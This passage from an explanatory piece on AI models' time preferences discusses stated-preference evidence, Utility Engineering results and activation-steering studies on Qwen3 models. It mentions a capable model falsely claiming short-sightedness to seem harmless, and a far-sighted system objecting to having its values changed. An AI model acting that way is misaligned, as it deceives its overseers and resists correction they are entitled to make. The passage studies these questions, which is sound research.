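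Answers about money also mix pure time preference with the returns that money could earn. A question about the two sealed colonies would avoid this, but the answer would still be only a statement about an imaginary case. A model may be repeating what a sensible person would say, and a capable one could claim to be short-sighted to seem harmless.

Stated choices are still some evidence. In more than 60% of the open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering*, the largest models picked the option they had rated highest. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal was large. The paper stresses that this result doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. If the pattern carried over to behaviour, a far-sighted system might object to becoming short-sighted.

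Developers may be able to make a model more short-sighted without retraining it. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a pattern in Qwen3-32B's internal activity that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. Steering the model by adding or subtracting this pattern as it ran strongly shifted its choices between earlier and later payments, in either direction. Moderate steering also improved a measure of its ability to plan trips. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used steering to raise the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, but stronger steering made the model's writing worse. They leave tests on autonomous agents to later work, so it isn't yet known whether steering would make an agent abandon a long plan or only change what it says about money.
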